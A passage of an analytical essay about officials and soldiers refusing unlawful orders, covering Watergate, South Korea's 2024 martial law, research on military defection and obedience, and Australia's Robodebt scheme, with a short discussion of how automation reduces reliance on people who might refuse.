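Nixon needed only one official willing to sign Cox's dismissal, because the power to dismiss him belonged to whoever was serving as attorney general. The law set out who would take over if the post fell vacant, so that the department would always have someone in charge. Each refusal therefore passed the power to the next official, and Nixon could have continued down the line if Bork had refused. Kapp, by contrast, had needed whole ministries to draft and send out his orders in Berlin in 1920.

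Three members of Congress sued. In *Nader v. Bork*, the federal judge Gerhard Gesell (1973) ruled on 14 November that the dismissal was illegal. The regulation had the force of law and allowed Bork to dismiss Cox only for extraordinary impropriety, which Bork admitted Cox had not committed. Bork had revoked the regulation three days after the dismissal, then issued a virtually identical one less than three weeks later. Gesell called this "simply a ruse" to get rid of Cox. He said the promises to the Senate had no legal effect on their own, and that without the regulation an attorney general could have fired Cox for any reason. His reasoning relied on Congress's power to limit dismissals, which the Supreme Court has since revisited in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

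In his ruling, Gesell refused to order Cox's reinstatement. Cox had not joined the lawsuit or asked for his job back, and a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had taken office on 5 November. Reinstating Cox would have halted the investigation until he took over again.

### From the refusals to the resignation

Richardson and Ruckelshaus failed to stop Cox's dismissal, but they made it impossible to present as routine. The public reaction was so strong that Nixon accepted a successor to Cox with similar powers, and members of Congress began to consider impeachment. In February 1974 the House of Representatives voted 410 to 4 to authorise a formal inquiry.

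Jaworski went to court for more tapes. Nixon claimed executive privilege, a president's right to keep some communications confidential. On 24 July 1974, in *United States v. Nixon*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this privilege could not justify withholding relevant evidence from a criminal trial. Eight justices took part, including three Nixon appointees. One of the tapes recorded him agreeing, days after the burglary, to use the Central Intelligence Agency to obstruct the investigation. His remaining support in Congress collapsed, and he resigned on 9 August.

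The refusals were only part of what stopped Nixon. Mark Felt, the second most senior official at the FBI, had secretly guided reporters at the *Washington Post* since 1972, and Dean had turned against Nixon and testified. Jaworski's case would have been much weaker if Nixon had not recorded himself or had destroyed the tapes early on. Nixon also obeyed the court, which had no force of its own to take the tapes from him.

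Unlike Richardson's refusal, Walters's stopped the audits immediately but was private, so voters knew nothing about the list when they re-elected Nixon. Congress learned of it only in 1973, and Walters handed over the envelope that July after a written request from a congressional tax committee. The list and his affidavits then became evidence in the impeachment inquiry. The House Judiciary Committee's second article of impeachment accused Nixon, among other things, of trying to have the IRS carry out discriminatory audits. Because the prosecutor's office had survived Cox's dismissal, it was also able to seek evidence. In June 1974 a judge ordered that Jaworski should receive the recording of a conversation in which Nixon, Haldeman and Dean had discussed the IRS's reluctance to cooperate.

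### Schlesinger's instruction to the military

Two weeks after Nixon resigned, newspapers reported that Defence Secretary James Schlesinger had taken precautions against irregular military orders from the White House. The *New York Times* headline, quoted by TIME, was that the Pentagon "Kept Tight Rein in Last Days of Nixon Rule". The source was Schlesinger, who had talked to journalists over lunch, according to *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, an official history by the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office.

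In an interview years later, Schlesinger told the office's historians that any White House order arriving "other than through me" was to go to him, "not to be acted upon". He said he wanted to protect the chain of command. Gerald Ford, then the new president, had been furious and thought it "inexcusable" for a defence secretary to suggest that commanders might take part in something illegal.

Historians disagree about whether Schlesinger gave the instruction. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story rests on his word alone. No document from the time records it. General George Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent commanders a message on 8 August asking for more vigilance, and the two messages sent in Schlesinger's name the next day were routine expressions of loyalty to Ford. Several senior officers later called the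 messages unnecessary or insulting. The Daily Beast's *The Most Patriotic Act of Treason in American History* (Troy, 2017) replies that most historians believe Schlesinger, and asks who would have put such an order in writing. It also offers second-hand support, reporting that Brown told the other chiefs he had just had "the strangest conversation" with the defence secretary. Schlesinger therefore probably said something to Brown, but his exact words remain uncertain.

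Whether Schlesinger had the authority to give his instruction depends on its wording. Military orders normally passed from the president through the defence secretary to the commanders. If Schlesinger asked only to see orders that had bypassed him, he was enforcing the usual procedure. Taylor reports Brown as saying that the Pentagon's command centre would have caught such an order anyway. Troy describes a stronger instruction, to ignore any White House military initiative without Schlesinger's signature. Schlesinger had no legal authority for that instruction, which would have given an unelected cabinet member a veto over the commander-in-chief. Nixon could have dismissed him, but in an emergency he might have lost critical time before finding out that his commanders were waiting for Schlesinger's approval to carry out a lawful order.

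No evidence has emerged that Nixon planned to use troops to stay in office, so Schlesinger's instruction did not stop anything. It became public only after Nixon resigned.

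## South Korea's martial law order of December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, which puts the army in charge of civil government, and sent soldiers into the National Assembly, the country's parliament. South Korean officers had to decide whether to use troops against the legislature, a decision that Schlesinger's commanders never had to make about Congress.

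Yoon, a conservative, had won the presidency in 2022, but the opposition Democratic Party controlled the Assembly. The Assembly had brought 22 motions to impeach officials during his term, and one of its committees had just cut his 2025 budget. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, but the president must end it if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it. Members are immune from arrest under martial law unless caught committing a crime. Yoon's plan therefore depended on stopping the Assembly from gathering 151 votes to end martial law.

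By the time Yoon declared martial law, he had replaced a defence minister who would probably have objected. Yeo In-hyung, the head of military counterintelligence, later testified that at a dinner in March 2024 Yoon had talked about declaring martial law, and that the defence minister, Shin Won-sik, had opposed it. In September Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, who had attended the same high school as Yoon. At his confirmation hearing, Kim dismissed talk of martial law as out of date and asked whether the military would even follow such an order.

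### From the decree to the withdrawal

At about 7 p.m. on 3 December, Yoon and Kim met the national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, and the Seoul police chief, Kim Bong-sik. They gave the police chiefs a list of people to arrest and a plan to occupy the Assembly and the National Election Commission, where Yoon hoped to find proof of electoral fraud. At 10:17 p.m. Yoon met part of his cabinet for five minutes. Most of the ministers objected, but he declared martial law on television at 10:27.

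Kim Yong-hyun then told Yeo to arrest the politicians on the list, and warned senior commanders by video that he would punish insubordination. Police had closed the Assembly's entrances by 11:04. Yoon had made the army chief of staff, Park An-su, martial law commander, and at 11:25 Park issued a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

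The opposition leader, Lee Jae Myung, was already on his way to the Assembly, streaming the journey live to 70,000 viewers and asking citizens to come. He climbed over a fence to get in, as did the speaker, Woo Won-shik, and people in the crowd helped other lawmakers past the police. Helicopters reached the grounds at about 11:50 p.m. Staff blocked the doors with furniture and sprayed soldiers with fire extinguishers, but special forces broke windows and entered the building at 12:36 a.m.

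The session opened at 12:48. At about the same time, Yoon ordered the special forces to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside", as the Constitutional Court later found. At 1:02 all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law.

Soldiers began to withdraw nine minutes later, more than three hours before Yoon accepted the vote at 4:26. His cabinet formally lifted martial law at 4:30. Until the vote, Korean commanders could not answer as Brecht had answered Kapp's man, because their orders came from an elected president. The Assembly's decision gave them a lawful reason to stop.

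### Who held back and who obeyed

Soldiers also raided the election commission's headquarters, took the phones of staff on duty and photographed the computer systems. The counterintelligence troops Yeo had sent to the commission's training centre in Suwon questioned their orders and stalled, driving slowly and stopping at motorway rest areas. According to an opposition lawmaker's report, some soldiers sent to the commission's sites killed time eating noodles at a convenience store. The same report accused Brigadier General Kim Dae-woo of assaulting a major who questioned the deployment and forcing him onto a bus.

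Hong Jang-won, the deputy head of the National Intelligence Service, testified that Yoon telephoned him at 10:53 p.m. and told him to help Yeo's command, and that Yeo then gave him a list of people to find. Hong refused to help, and Yoon dismissed him. On 6 December, Hong told the Assembly the names he could remember. The Constitutional Court later confirmed the call and Yeo's request, and found that the search covered 14 people, including the speaker, party leaders and a former chief justice.

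Other officials refused some instructions and obeyed others. Cho, the police chief, said he had ignored Yeo's request to track the politicians because it was illegal and there were no arrest warrants. His officers still kept lawmakers out of the Assembly. The Constitutional Court removed him from office in December 2025 because he had "actively disrupted" the Assembly's work (Newsday, 2025).

Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the Army Special Warfare Command, had sent most of the special forces to the Assembly. He told lawmakers three days later that he had forbidden his officers to hand out live ammunition and ordered the troops to stay out of the chamber because removing lawmakers would be illegal. His account helped convict Yoon, but Kwak had his own prosecution to think about when he gave it.

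Some of the delay came from ordinary procedure. From 10:48 p.m. the special forces repeatedly asked the Capital Defense Command to let their helicopters through restricted airspace. Officers there refused because they did not know the purpose of the flights, and approved them only at 11:31. The interior minister also telephoned the head of the fire service with an instruction to cut off power and water to critical media outlets. The fire chief passed the instruction down, but nobody acted on it.

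### Impeachment and the Constitutional Court

South Korea's Assembly can impeach a president by a two-thirds vote, which suspends the president until the Constitutional Court decides on permanent removal. A first attempt on 7 December failed because most of Yoon's party boycotted the vote, so too few members took part. A week later 204 members voted to impeach him.

On 4 April 2025 all eight justices voted to remove Yoon. In their judgment (translated in Korea Pro's *Full text*, 2025), they rejected his claim that he had only meant to warn the public about the opposition. They found that no emergency existed, that the cabinet had not properly discussed the decree, and that he had used troops to obstruct the Assembly.

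The Constitutional Court wrote that President Yoon's view of the Assembly's conduct deserved political respect, that the opposition had passed only cuts to his budget, and that its many impeachment motions had raised concerns about political misuse. But he could veto bills, challenge impeachments in court and campaign in the next election. The objection that officials who resist an elected leader are overriding the voters is weaker here, because voters had also elected the Assembly.

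The justices said that neither the Assembly's vote within hours nor the limited harm that followed made Yoon's conduct less serious. They said the quick vote was possible only because of public resistance and "the passive execution of duties by the military and police".

### What software could have changed

The justices credited citizens, soldiers and police together. The timeline of events is the only basis for inferring each group's separate effect, or what automated systems might have done in their place.

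The delay in granting airspace clearance may have mattered more than any deliberate refusal. With immediate clearance, the helicopters could probably have landed soon after 11 p.m., when Lee and Woo were still getting into the grounds and staff had not yet barricaded the doors. The officers who delayed the helicopters were applying a rule about unexplained flights and did not need to judge whether martial law was lawful.

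The order to drag out lawmakers came much later. To prevent a majority, the soldiers would have needed to break into the chamber and remove 40 of the 190 members in roughly 12 to 22 minutes. Furniture and fire extinguishers would not have stopped about 300 soldiers who were ready to hurt people, so the soldiers' restraint probably mattered a lot by then. But that restraint helped only because enough lawmakers were already inside. The police cordon had failed to keep them out, partly because of the crowd, which had learned of the emergency from television and live streams.

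Software could have done some of the work that people refused or delayed:

- **Finding the people on the list.** A system with access to phone-location data could have traced most of them within minutes, without asking Hong or Cho. This is the clearest case, because only officials' refusals stood in the way. It might not have decided the outcome, since Lee was broadcasting his own journey and still reached the chamber.
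- **Clearing the helicopters.** An automated system could have approved the flights at 10:48 if its designers had given the defence minister's requests priority. If they had programmed it to reject any flight without a stated purpose, it would have held up the helicopters just as the officers did.
- **Silencing the media.** Where an operator can switch off power or internet connections remotely, a single command could have replaced the telephone calls that led nowhere. It would also have made it harder to summon a crowd.

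Surrounding the Assembly, breaking its windows and carrying people out of the chamber needed hundreds of people, any of whom could deliberately work slowly, and no software of the time could have replaced them. Copying the election commission's data would also have required a break-in, by soldiers or by hackers, because the commission ran its own computers. Automation would therefore have helped Yoon most in the first hour. If soldiers had landed earlier and arrest teams had known where the party leaders were, he might not have needed anyone to storm the chamber.

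Soldiers could hear about the Assembly's vote and judge for themselves what it meant, but the vote would not have stopped an automated operation unless the system had been designed to treat it as binding.

### Verdicts on those who gave and carried out the orders

Criminal courts have given severe sentences to commanders, including some who held back. The table lists the main sentences that trial courts imposed for insurrection in 2026, as reported in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon's defense minister gets 30 years as others face prison* (2026) and The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026) and *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

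| Defendant | Part in the events | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | Led the insurrection | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | Planned the deployment and drafted the decree | 30 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | Tried to have politicians arrested | 18 years |
| Noh Sang-won, former intelligence commander | Helped with the planning as a civilian | 18 years |
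| Lee Jin-woo, Capital Defense commander | Sent troops to the Assembly | 15 years |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Blocked the Assembly | 12 years |
| Moon Sang-ho, Defense Intelligence commander | Sent troops to the election commission | 12 years |
| Kim Hyun-tae, special forces unit commander | Led the troops who broke the windows | 12 years |
| Park An-su, martial law commander | Issued the decree | 10 years |
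| Kim Bong-sik, Seoul police chief | Blocked the Assembly | 10 years |
| Kwak Jong-keun, Special Warfare commander | Sent special forces to the Assembly | 9 years |

The judges who sentenced Yoon in February also ruled on officials who had learned of the plan only on the day of the order. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the judges held that such officials were guilty if they understood the plan's purpose while taking part. The police chiefs had let soldiers in while keeping lawmakers out, and the judges treated this as evidence that the chiefs understood the purpose.

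In their September judgment against the five generals, the judges distinguished between commanders and their subordinates. Lee Jin-woo had told his soldiers to go unarmed, and they used no direct force. 최 (2026) reported in *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형* that the judges counted this in his favour but attributed the lack of violence to the passivity of field commanders and soldiers and to citizens' resistance. The lack of violence did not excuse Lee, who had passed on Yoon's order to remove lawmakers. Park received some credit for banning tasers and blank rounds. The judges thought Kwak had played the leading role in deploying the special forces and trying to prevent the vote, which fits poorly with his own account of defiance. They reduced his sentence mainly because he had cooperated with investigators from the start.

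Yoon has appealed against his life sentence and maintains that declaring martial law was not an insurrection. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

In a separate case, Yoon was accused of sending drones over North Korea in October 2024 to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law. Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026) reported that the High Court cut his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026. His lawyers said the flights were a response to rubbish-carrying balloons launched by North Korea.

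Only one of Yoon's martial law sentences is final. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year term for bypassing cabinet members, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using his guards to resist arrest. The Korea Herald's *[Breaking] Supreme Court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence for obstructing arrest* (2026) describes how, in January 2025, the Presidential Security Service barricaded his residence against investigators who had a warrant. The Assembly had already suspended him by then, but his guards still obeyed him rather than the courts.

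A lower court sentenced the former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, to 15 years in prison, partly for calling ministers to the cabinet meeting so that the decree would look lawful. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court voted 9 to 3 to send his case back because prosecutors had not proved that he meant to help Yoon, according to WPXI's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister*. Han says he tried to talk Yoon out of declaring martial law. Calling the meeting could have served either purpose, since the ministers could have endorsed the decree or objected to it.

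### Proposals for a right to refuse

In July 2025 the Assembly amended the Martial Law Act to correct procedural failings that the crisis had exposed, as The Asia Business Daily's *Kwon Hyangyeop* (2025) reported. In May 2026 a change to the law on military service required that soldiers be taught about the constitution. Its sponsor hoped this would help them recognise unlawful orders, according to Asia Today's *군 장병들, 비상계엄 등 상황서 위법명령 식별력 강화된다*.

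Lawmakers have found it harder to agree on a right to disobey. Article 25 of the military service law requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. In November 2025 the defence ministry proposed letting them refuse clearly illegal orders without harm to their careers. Opposition lawmakers feared that soldiers would abuse such a right and disrupt the chain of command. The ministry's February 2026 draft included a right to raise objections, and by June the ministry was considering letting soldiers refuse in specified cases after first objecting, according to *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?* (Hwang, 2026).

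An objection procedure would protect a commander from subordinates who simply dislike an order, and would give a doubtful soldier a way to raise his doubts. The procedure would have been difficult to use inside the Assembly building, where at most 22 minutes passed between the order to drag out the lawmakers and their vote. If a soldier had to keep obeying until somebody ruled on his objection, the ruling would probably have come too late.

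## How often soldiers and officials refuse, and when refusal works

Brecht, Richardson and the Korean troops who stopped at motorway rest areas are well known to historians because they refused or stalled. Officials who simply pass on an order seldom write memoirs about it, so a collection of famous cases makes refusal look more common than it is. There is also an opposite bias, because a leader who expects officials or soldiers to refuse may never give the order.

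Researchers can partly correct for the bias towards famous cases by choosing a type of crisis in advance and counting every crisis of that type, including those in which everyone obeyed.

### Armies facing mass protests

*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) identifies 40 crises in dictatorships between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded that the ruler step down, the police had failed to contain it, and the ruler needed the army to survive. The army used large-scale violence against the protesters in 19 cases, declined to do so or sided with the protesters in 15, and staged a coup in six. Rulers therefore lost the army's support in 21 of the 40 crises.

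That rate does not apply to ordinary orders. Croissant and colleagues left out protests that met with little repression because they assumed that a ruler calls in the army only after other forces have failed, so every regime on their list was already in serious trouble. They also classified each army as a whole, so a general who refused alone counts as part of an obedient army if the other units opened fire.

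Armies abandoned the ruler without a coup in 11 of the 21 crises between 1974 and 1999, but in only one of the eight between 2010 and 2014 (Tunisia). Harvard's Ash Center, in *Nonviolent Action Lab*, estimates that about 90% of mass movements for democracy since 2010 have been defeated.

Rulers left office within a year in 13 of the 15 cases in which the army refused, and in 12 of the 19 in which it attacked the protesters. With so few cases, chance alone could produce a gap of that size. A ruler's fall also does not mean that his order was stopped. In Poland in 1970, the Communist leader Władysław Gomułka lost his job soon after the army and police shot striking shipyard workers.

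*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) is the source of the most quoted figure on defections. It compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and counted a defection only when security forces stopped carrying out orders on a large scale, not when individuals deserted. It reported that defections made nonviolent campaigns 46 times likelier to succeed, though the figure multiplies the ratio of successes to failures rather than the probability of success. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every two failures, similar campaigns with defections would succeed 23 times for every failure, which raises the success rate from 33% to 96%.

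That is still a very large effect, and the estimate is probably too high. It is based on 94 campaigns. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded any defection up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the movement was already winning, and they say their design cannot establish cause. They also acknowledge that their data omit campaigns that governments crushed at the start, in which soldiers presumably obeyed. About 48% of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without a large defection.

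Chenoweth and Stephan's wider claim, that peaceful campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, is now in dispute. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-examined the book-length version of the study, *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Chenoweth and Stephan 2011). They found some misreported results, and an advantage for nonviolence that did not hold up under modest changes to the statistical models. The book now has an erratum and corrected tables dated April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page also lists a reply from August, whose title describes the evidence as "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mainly about whether peaceful methods work better than violent ones, and does not settle how much defections matter.

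The 2008 article found no significant link between peaceful methods and defection. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2026), in *Disaggregating Defection*, suggest that earlier work lumped together different kinds of disloyalty. In their data, security forces are more likely to shirk, criticise the regime or withdraw their support when they face nonviolent campaigns, and more likely to desert or change sides in violent conflicts. Soldiers facing an unarmed crowd can do their jobs badly and stay in their units, as some did in Seoul.

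### Coups and what soldiers expect of each other

A soldier deciding whether to obey has to guess what other soldiers will do. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* builds a theory of coups on this problem, using 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. According to a review in War on the Rocks, scholars seldom study failed coups, but these make up about half of Singh's cases.

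Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this with the more familiar ideas that the side with more weapons or more public support wins. An officer who joins the losing side may face a firing squad, and officers who split evenly may start a civil war. Plotters therefore seize broadcasting stations to convince everyone that they have already won. Coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones, because senior officers can use meetings and the chain of command to learn and shape what their colleagues expect.

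Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters wait until their chances of success justify the risk of hanging, so the success rate mostly measures how much risk they will accept. Coups that nobody dared to launch are missing from the data. The failure rate therefore does not mean that soldiers refuse plotters half the time.

### Beijing, 1989

On 18 May 1989, after weeks of student-led protests in Tiananmen Square, the regional military command in Beijing summoned Major General Xu Qinxian from hospital. Xu led the elite 38th Group Army, and his superiors ordered him to send 15,000 soldiers, with armoured vehicles and ammunition, into the capital by 20 May to enforce martial law.

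Xu became famous for refusing the martial law order, but footage of his secret court martial, which surfaced online in November 2025, makes his conduct look less clear-cut. Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025) dates the trial to 17 March 1990. In the transcript, Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu says he told his superiors that a mass political movement needed a political solution. If they had to use force, he thought the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He worried that soldiers could not tell good people from bad in a crowd. He wanted the country's leading bodies to discuss the order, and said the legislature could discuss it too.

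Xu also said that his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him. But he then telephoned the order to Wang Fuyi, the political commissar who represented the Communist Party in his army's command. Xu told the court that his unit should carry out the order but that he was unwilling to take part himself. The prosecutors treated this as disobedience. Xu's lawyer called it "passive non-execution" and distinguished it from obstructing the troops.

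*Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) adds that fellow officers persuaded Xu to lead the operation the next day, and he began giving instructions. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the commission that runs the Chinese military, had decided the previous night to remove him. The 38th Group Army set off without him, but residents blocked its way on 20 May, which delayed the operation far more than Xu had. The army returned in force in early June, and soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed protesters in and around the square. According to Croissant and colleagues, no intact unit joined the protesters. The court sentenced Xu to five years in prison.

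Others shared Xu's doubts. Torigian mentions that seven retired generals wrote a letter calling for a peaceful solution, two retired marshals made a similar appeal, and the party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, refused to enforce martial law. But Zhao accepted that Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, was entitled to decide. Torigian argues that this generation could not reject Deng without rejecting the party that gave their lives meaning, and that open resistance would have brought worse punishment on themselves and others. Private doubts were common, but no alternative authority emerged for commanders to obey.

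### Moscow, 1991

Soldiers in Moscow had a rival leader they could obey during the attempted coup of August 1991. On 19 August a committee that included the Soviet defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, announced that it had taken power. It was holding President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home in Crimea, and it sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election that June, climbed onto a tank outside the Russian parliament building and called the takeover illegal. The main television news showed this that evening. Viewers also saw the committee's nominal leader, Gennady Yanayev, at a press conference with his hands shaking.

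The plotters planned to storm the parliament building in the early hours of 21 August with paratroopers, interior ministry troops and Alpha, a KGB special forces unit. Thousands of civilians stood in the way. Alpha's officers balked, and commanders of the other forces let each other know they would not take part. The assault never began, and the defence minister pulled the troops out of Moscow later that day.

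Officers had reason to exaggerate their defiance once the coup had failed, and leading plotters denied that anyone had given a final order to attack. Either way, the plotters could not rely on the units they needed. They held the top positions, which usually helps a coup succeed, but they left Yeltsin free and let him appear on television. After that, an officer who refused could expect others to refuse too and an elected president to protect him.

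### Milgram's experiments

Historical cases cannot isolate the effect of having others who also refuse, because Beijing and Moscow differed in so many other ways. The psychologist Stanley Milgram could vary one circumstance at a time in his experiments. In 1961 and 1962 he recruited volunteers at Yale University for what they thought was a study of memory. An experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer, starting at 15 volts and rising to 450. The man was an actor and the shocks were fake, but the volunteers could hear him protest and eventually fall silent. Milgram counted how many volunteers continued to 450 volts.

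| What Milgram changed | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 65% |
| Somebody else pressed the switch while the volunteer did another task | 93% |
| The experimenter left and gave orders by telephone | About 21% |
| Two fellow volunteers, both actors, refused to go on | 10% |
| Two experimenters gave conflicting orders | 0% |

These groups were small, most with 40 people and the last with 20, but similar people obeyed almost always or never depending on their situation. When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, some volunteers secretly gave weaker shocks while telling him they were following instructions. Everyone stopped when the orders conflicted, which resembles the effect of the Assembly's vote on the troops in Seoul. The 93% figure may matter most for automated government, where many people run one part of a process and never deliver the harm themselves.

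Later critics have weakened some of Milgram's conclusions. Gina Perry, who studied his archives for *Behind the Shock Machine* (2013), found that the experimenter often departed from his script to press people who wanted to stop. Many volunteers also suspected a trick. A 2020 reanalysis by Perry and colleagues showed that those who believed the man was in pain were less likely to obey. This suggests that the 65% figure overstates people's willingness to cause real harm. But Milgram's volunteers could walk out without penalty, whereas a soldier who refuses may go to prison.

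Jerry Burger repeated part of Milgram's experiment for *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. 70% of volunteers were ready to continue past that point, slightly fewer than in Milgram's version. When volunteers first saw an actor refuse, 63% were still ready to go on, a difference small enough to be chance. A single dissenter may not be enough to make others refuse, although Burger's dissenter also stopped earlier than Milgram's two, when the victim had barely begun to complain.

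### What civil servants say and do

Nobody has counted refusals by civil servants as Croissant and colleagues counted those by armies. Most of the evidence comes from surveys. *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021) studied "guerrilla bureaucracy", in which officials covertly work against policies they think harm the public. It surveyed 1,700 Brazilian public servants under President Michel Temer, whose government many Brazilians considered illegitimate and corrupt, according to Meyer-Sahling (2021). Schuster and colleagues expected more resistance from officials with strong public service motivation, a wish to serve the public that goes beyond pay and security.

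The answers supported this. More strongly motivated officials were more likely to report objecting to such policies or sabotaging them, and more likely to want to leave government. Schuster and colleagues conclude that motivated officials resist an unprincipled leader in the short run, but that their departures later leave the leader less constrained. A president who cannot dismiss these officials may therefore only need to wait for them to leave.

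These survey answers probably exaggerate how often officials resist, because answering a survey is much easier than sabotaging a policy and people like to think well of themselves. The answers also depend on the officials' own view of the public interest. An official who sabotages a lawful policy of an elected government can have as much public service motivation as one who blocks a theft.

Open objection, unlike sabotage, exposes an official's reasons to scrutiny. The Ideas Letter's *Bureaucracy Reconsidered* describes a Brazilian health official who reported in 2021 that President Jair Bolsonaro's appointees were pressing him to approve overpriced vaccines. Bolsonaro's government intimidated him, but his complaint led to an investigation that uncovered corruption.

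In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) studied the behaviour of US officials rather than their opinions, matching federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. Career officials did not leave in large numbers when the other party won the presidency. But the same procurement officers' contracts had larger cost overruns under a president from the opposing party, by about 8% of the average overrun. The researchers attribute this to lower morale, not deliberate resistance. The finding gives some support to politicians who complain that officials work less well for the other side, but it is far from evidence of a "deep state" that blocks whatever it dislikes.

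### Four conditions for stopping an order

The evidence supports four conditions under which a refusal is likely to stop an order:

- the person giving the order needs the person who refuses;
- the refuser learns of the order in time to affect it;
- a replacement is slow or costly to find;
- the refuser expects others to join in or offer protection.

The most basic condition is that the leader needs the people who refuse. A dictator cannot clear a square alone, and the formal model in *Repressive agent defections* (2019) starts from this dependence, which gives agents the chance to shirk. But a leader may need an institution without needing the person who heads it. Deng needed the soldiers of the 38th Group Army, and they could march without Xu once Wang had the order. Kapp needed the Berlin ministries as a whole, and their officials walked out. Automating the execution of orders reduces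 this need wherever software can do the institution's work, because only a few operators' consent then matters.

The timing condition is less straightforward. Officials who hear of an order only after its effects have begun can expose it or help a court reverse it, but they cannot stop it. But early notice also helps the order-giver if the refuser objects openly at once. Xu had two days' notice, and Yang used that time to replace him. The officers in Seoul who held up the helicopters delayed the operation without knowing what it was for, so they do not fit the condition.

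Nixon found someone to dismiss Cox within hours, and Yang removed Xu overnight. In Moscow the plotters had few units capable of storming a defended building, and no time to prepare others once those units refused. These cases suggest that refusal fails when the people who refuse are easy to replace. Many dictators protect themselves with coup-proofing, which includes creating rival forces and promoting loyal officers. This should make any one unit dispensable, but *Military Defection* (Dahl 2016) found that security forces were more likely to defect where rulers had used a broad range of such measures. Insecure rulers may use more of them, or the measures may cause resentment among officers who lose out.

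The kind of loyalty probably also matters. According to GIGA's *The Dictator's Endgame*, which draws on the same 40 crises as Croissant and colleagues, armies were more likely to attack protesters when civilian dictators had filled the command with loyalists from particular ethnic groups. Armies with no record of serious abuses were more willing to let the ruler fall, since they had less to fear from the next government.

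Expecting company or protection mainly makes people more likely to refuse. Milgram's two rebels, Singh's coups and the officers in Moscow all support this, as does Walters, who had Shultz behind him when he locked the list in his safe. Burger's experiment does not support it, and neither does the case of Xu, who spoke up with no sign that other commanders would follow. Some people refuse without expecting help, but their refusals are the least likely to stop the order because a leader has to replace only one person.

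AI agents could make this last condition easier or harder to meet, since copies of one model may all respond to an order in much the same way. The copies would then tend to refuse together or comply together, and if they complied, there would be no dissenting copy for anyone to join.

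## Australia's automated welfare debts, 2015 to 2019

Robodebt is the common name for an Australian government scheme that used software to calculate whether people had been overpaid welfare benefits and to demand the money back. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and the government later admitted that the calculation had no proper legal basis. The software could raise a debt without an official deciding the person's case, so Robodebt depended much less on its staff than Kapp and Yoon did on officials and soldiers, who could refuse to act.

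Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink and ran the software. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and legislation.

### How averaging produced false debts

Australian law bases many benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. But the tax office holds income totals for much longer periods, often a whole year.

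The federal judge Bernard Murphy (2021) described in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* how the software combined the two sets of records. It divided the tax office's figure evenly among the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the comparison suggested an overpayment, the software sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct their income. If the person did not reply in time, or sent too little evidence, the software treated the averaged figures as correct, recalculated the benefit and sent a second letter demanding the difference.

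Suppose a casual worker is on one employer's books all year and earns 26,000 Australian dollars, working 13 fortnights at $2,000 each and getting no shifts in the other 13. In each fortnight without work, she correctly reports no earnings and receives a benefit of $500. In this simplified version of the real rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100.

| In each fortnight without work | What happened | What the software assumed |
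|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 ($26,000 ÷ 26) |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 ($500 minus half of $900) |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Total overpayment in 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

She owes nothing, but the software calculates that she must repay $5,850 of the $6,500 she received. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn about the same amount every fortnight, and many people on benefits do casual or intermittent work. Murphy thought this flaw should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials.

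The government had a legitimate reason to look for overpayments, and some people had been overpaid. Of about 648,000 people in the class action before Murphy, roughly 202,000 got nothing from the settlement, largely because their final debts rested on payslips, bank statements or similar evidence. A gap between tax records and reported earnings was a good reason to ask people about their income, but it did not prove that they owed money.

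### The work that officials no longer did

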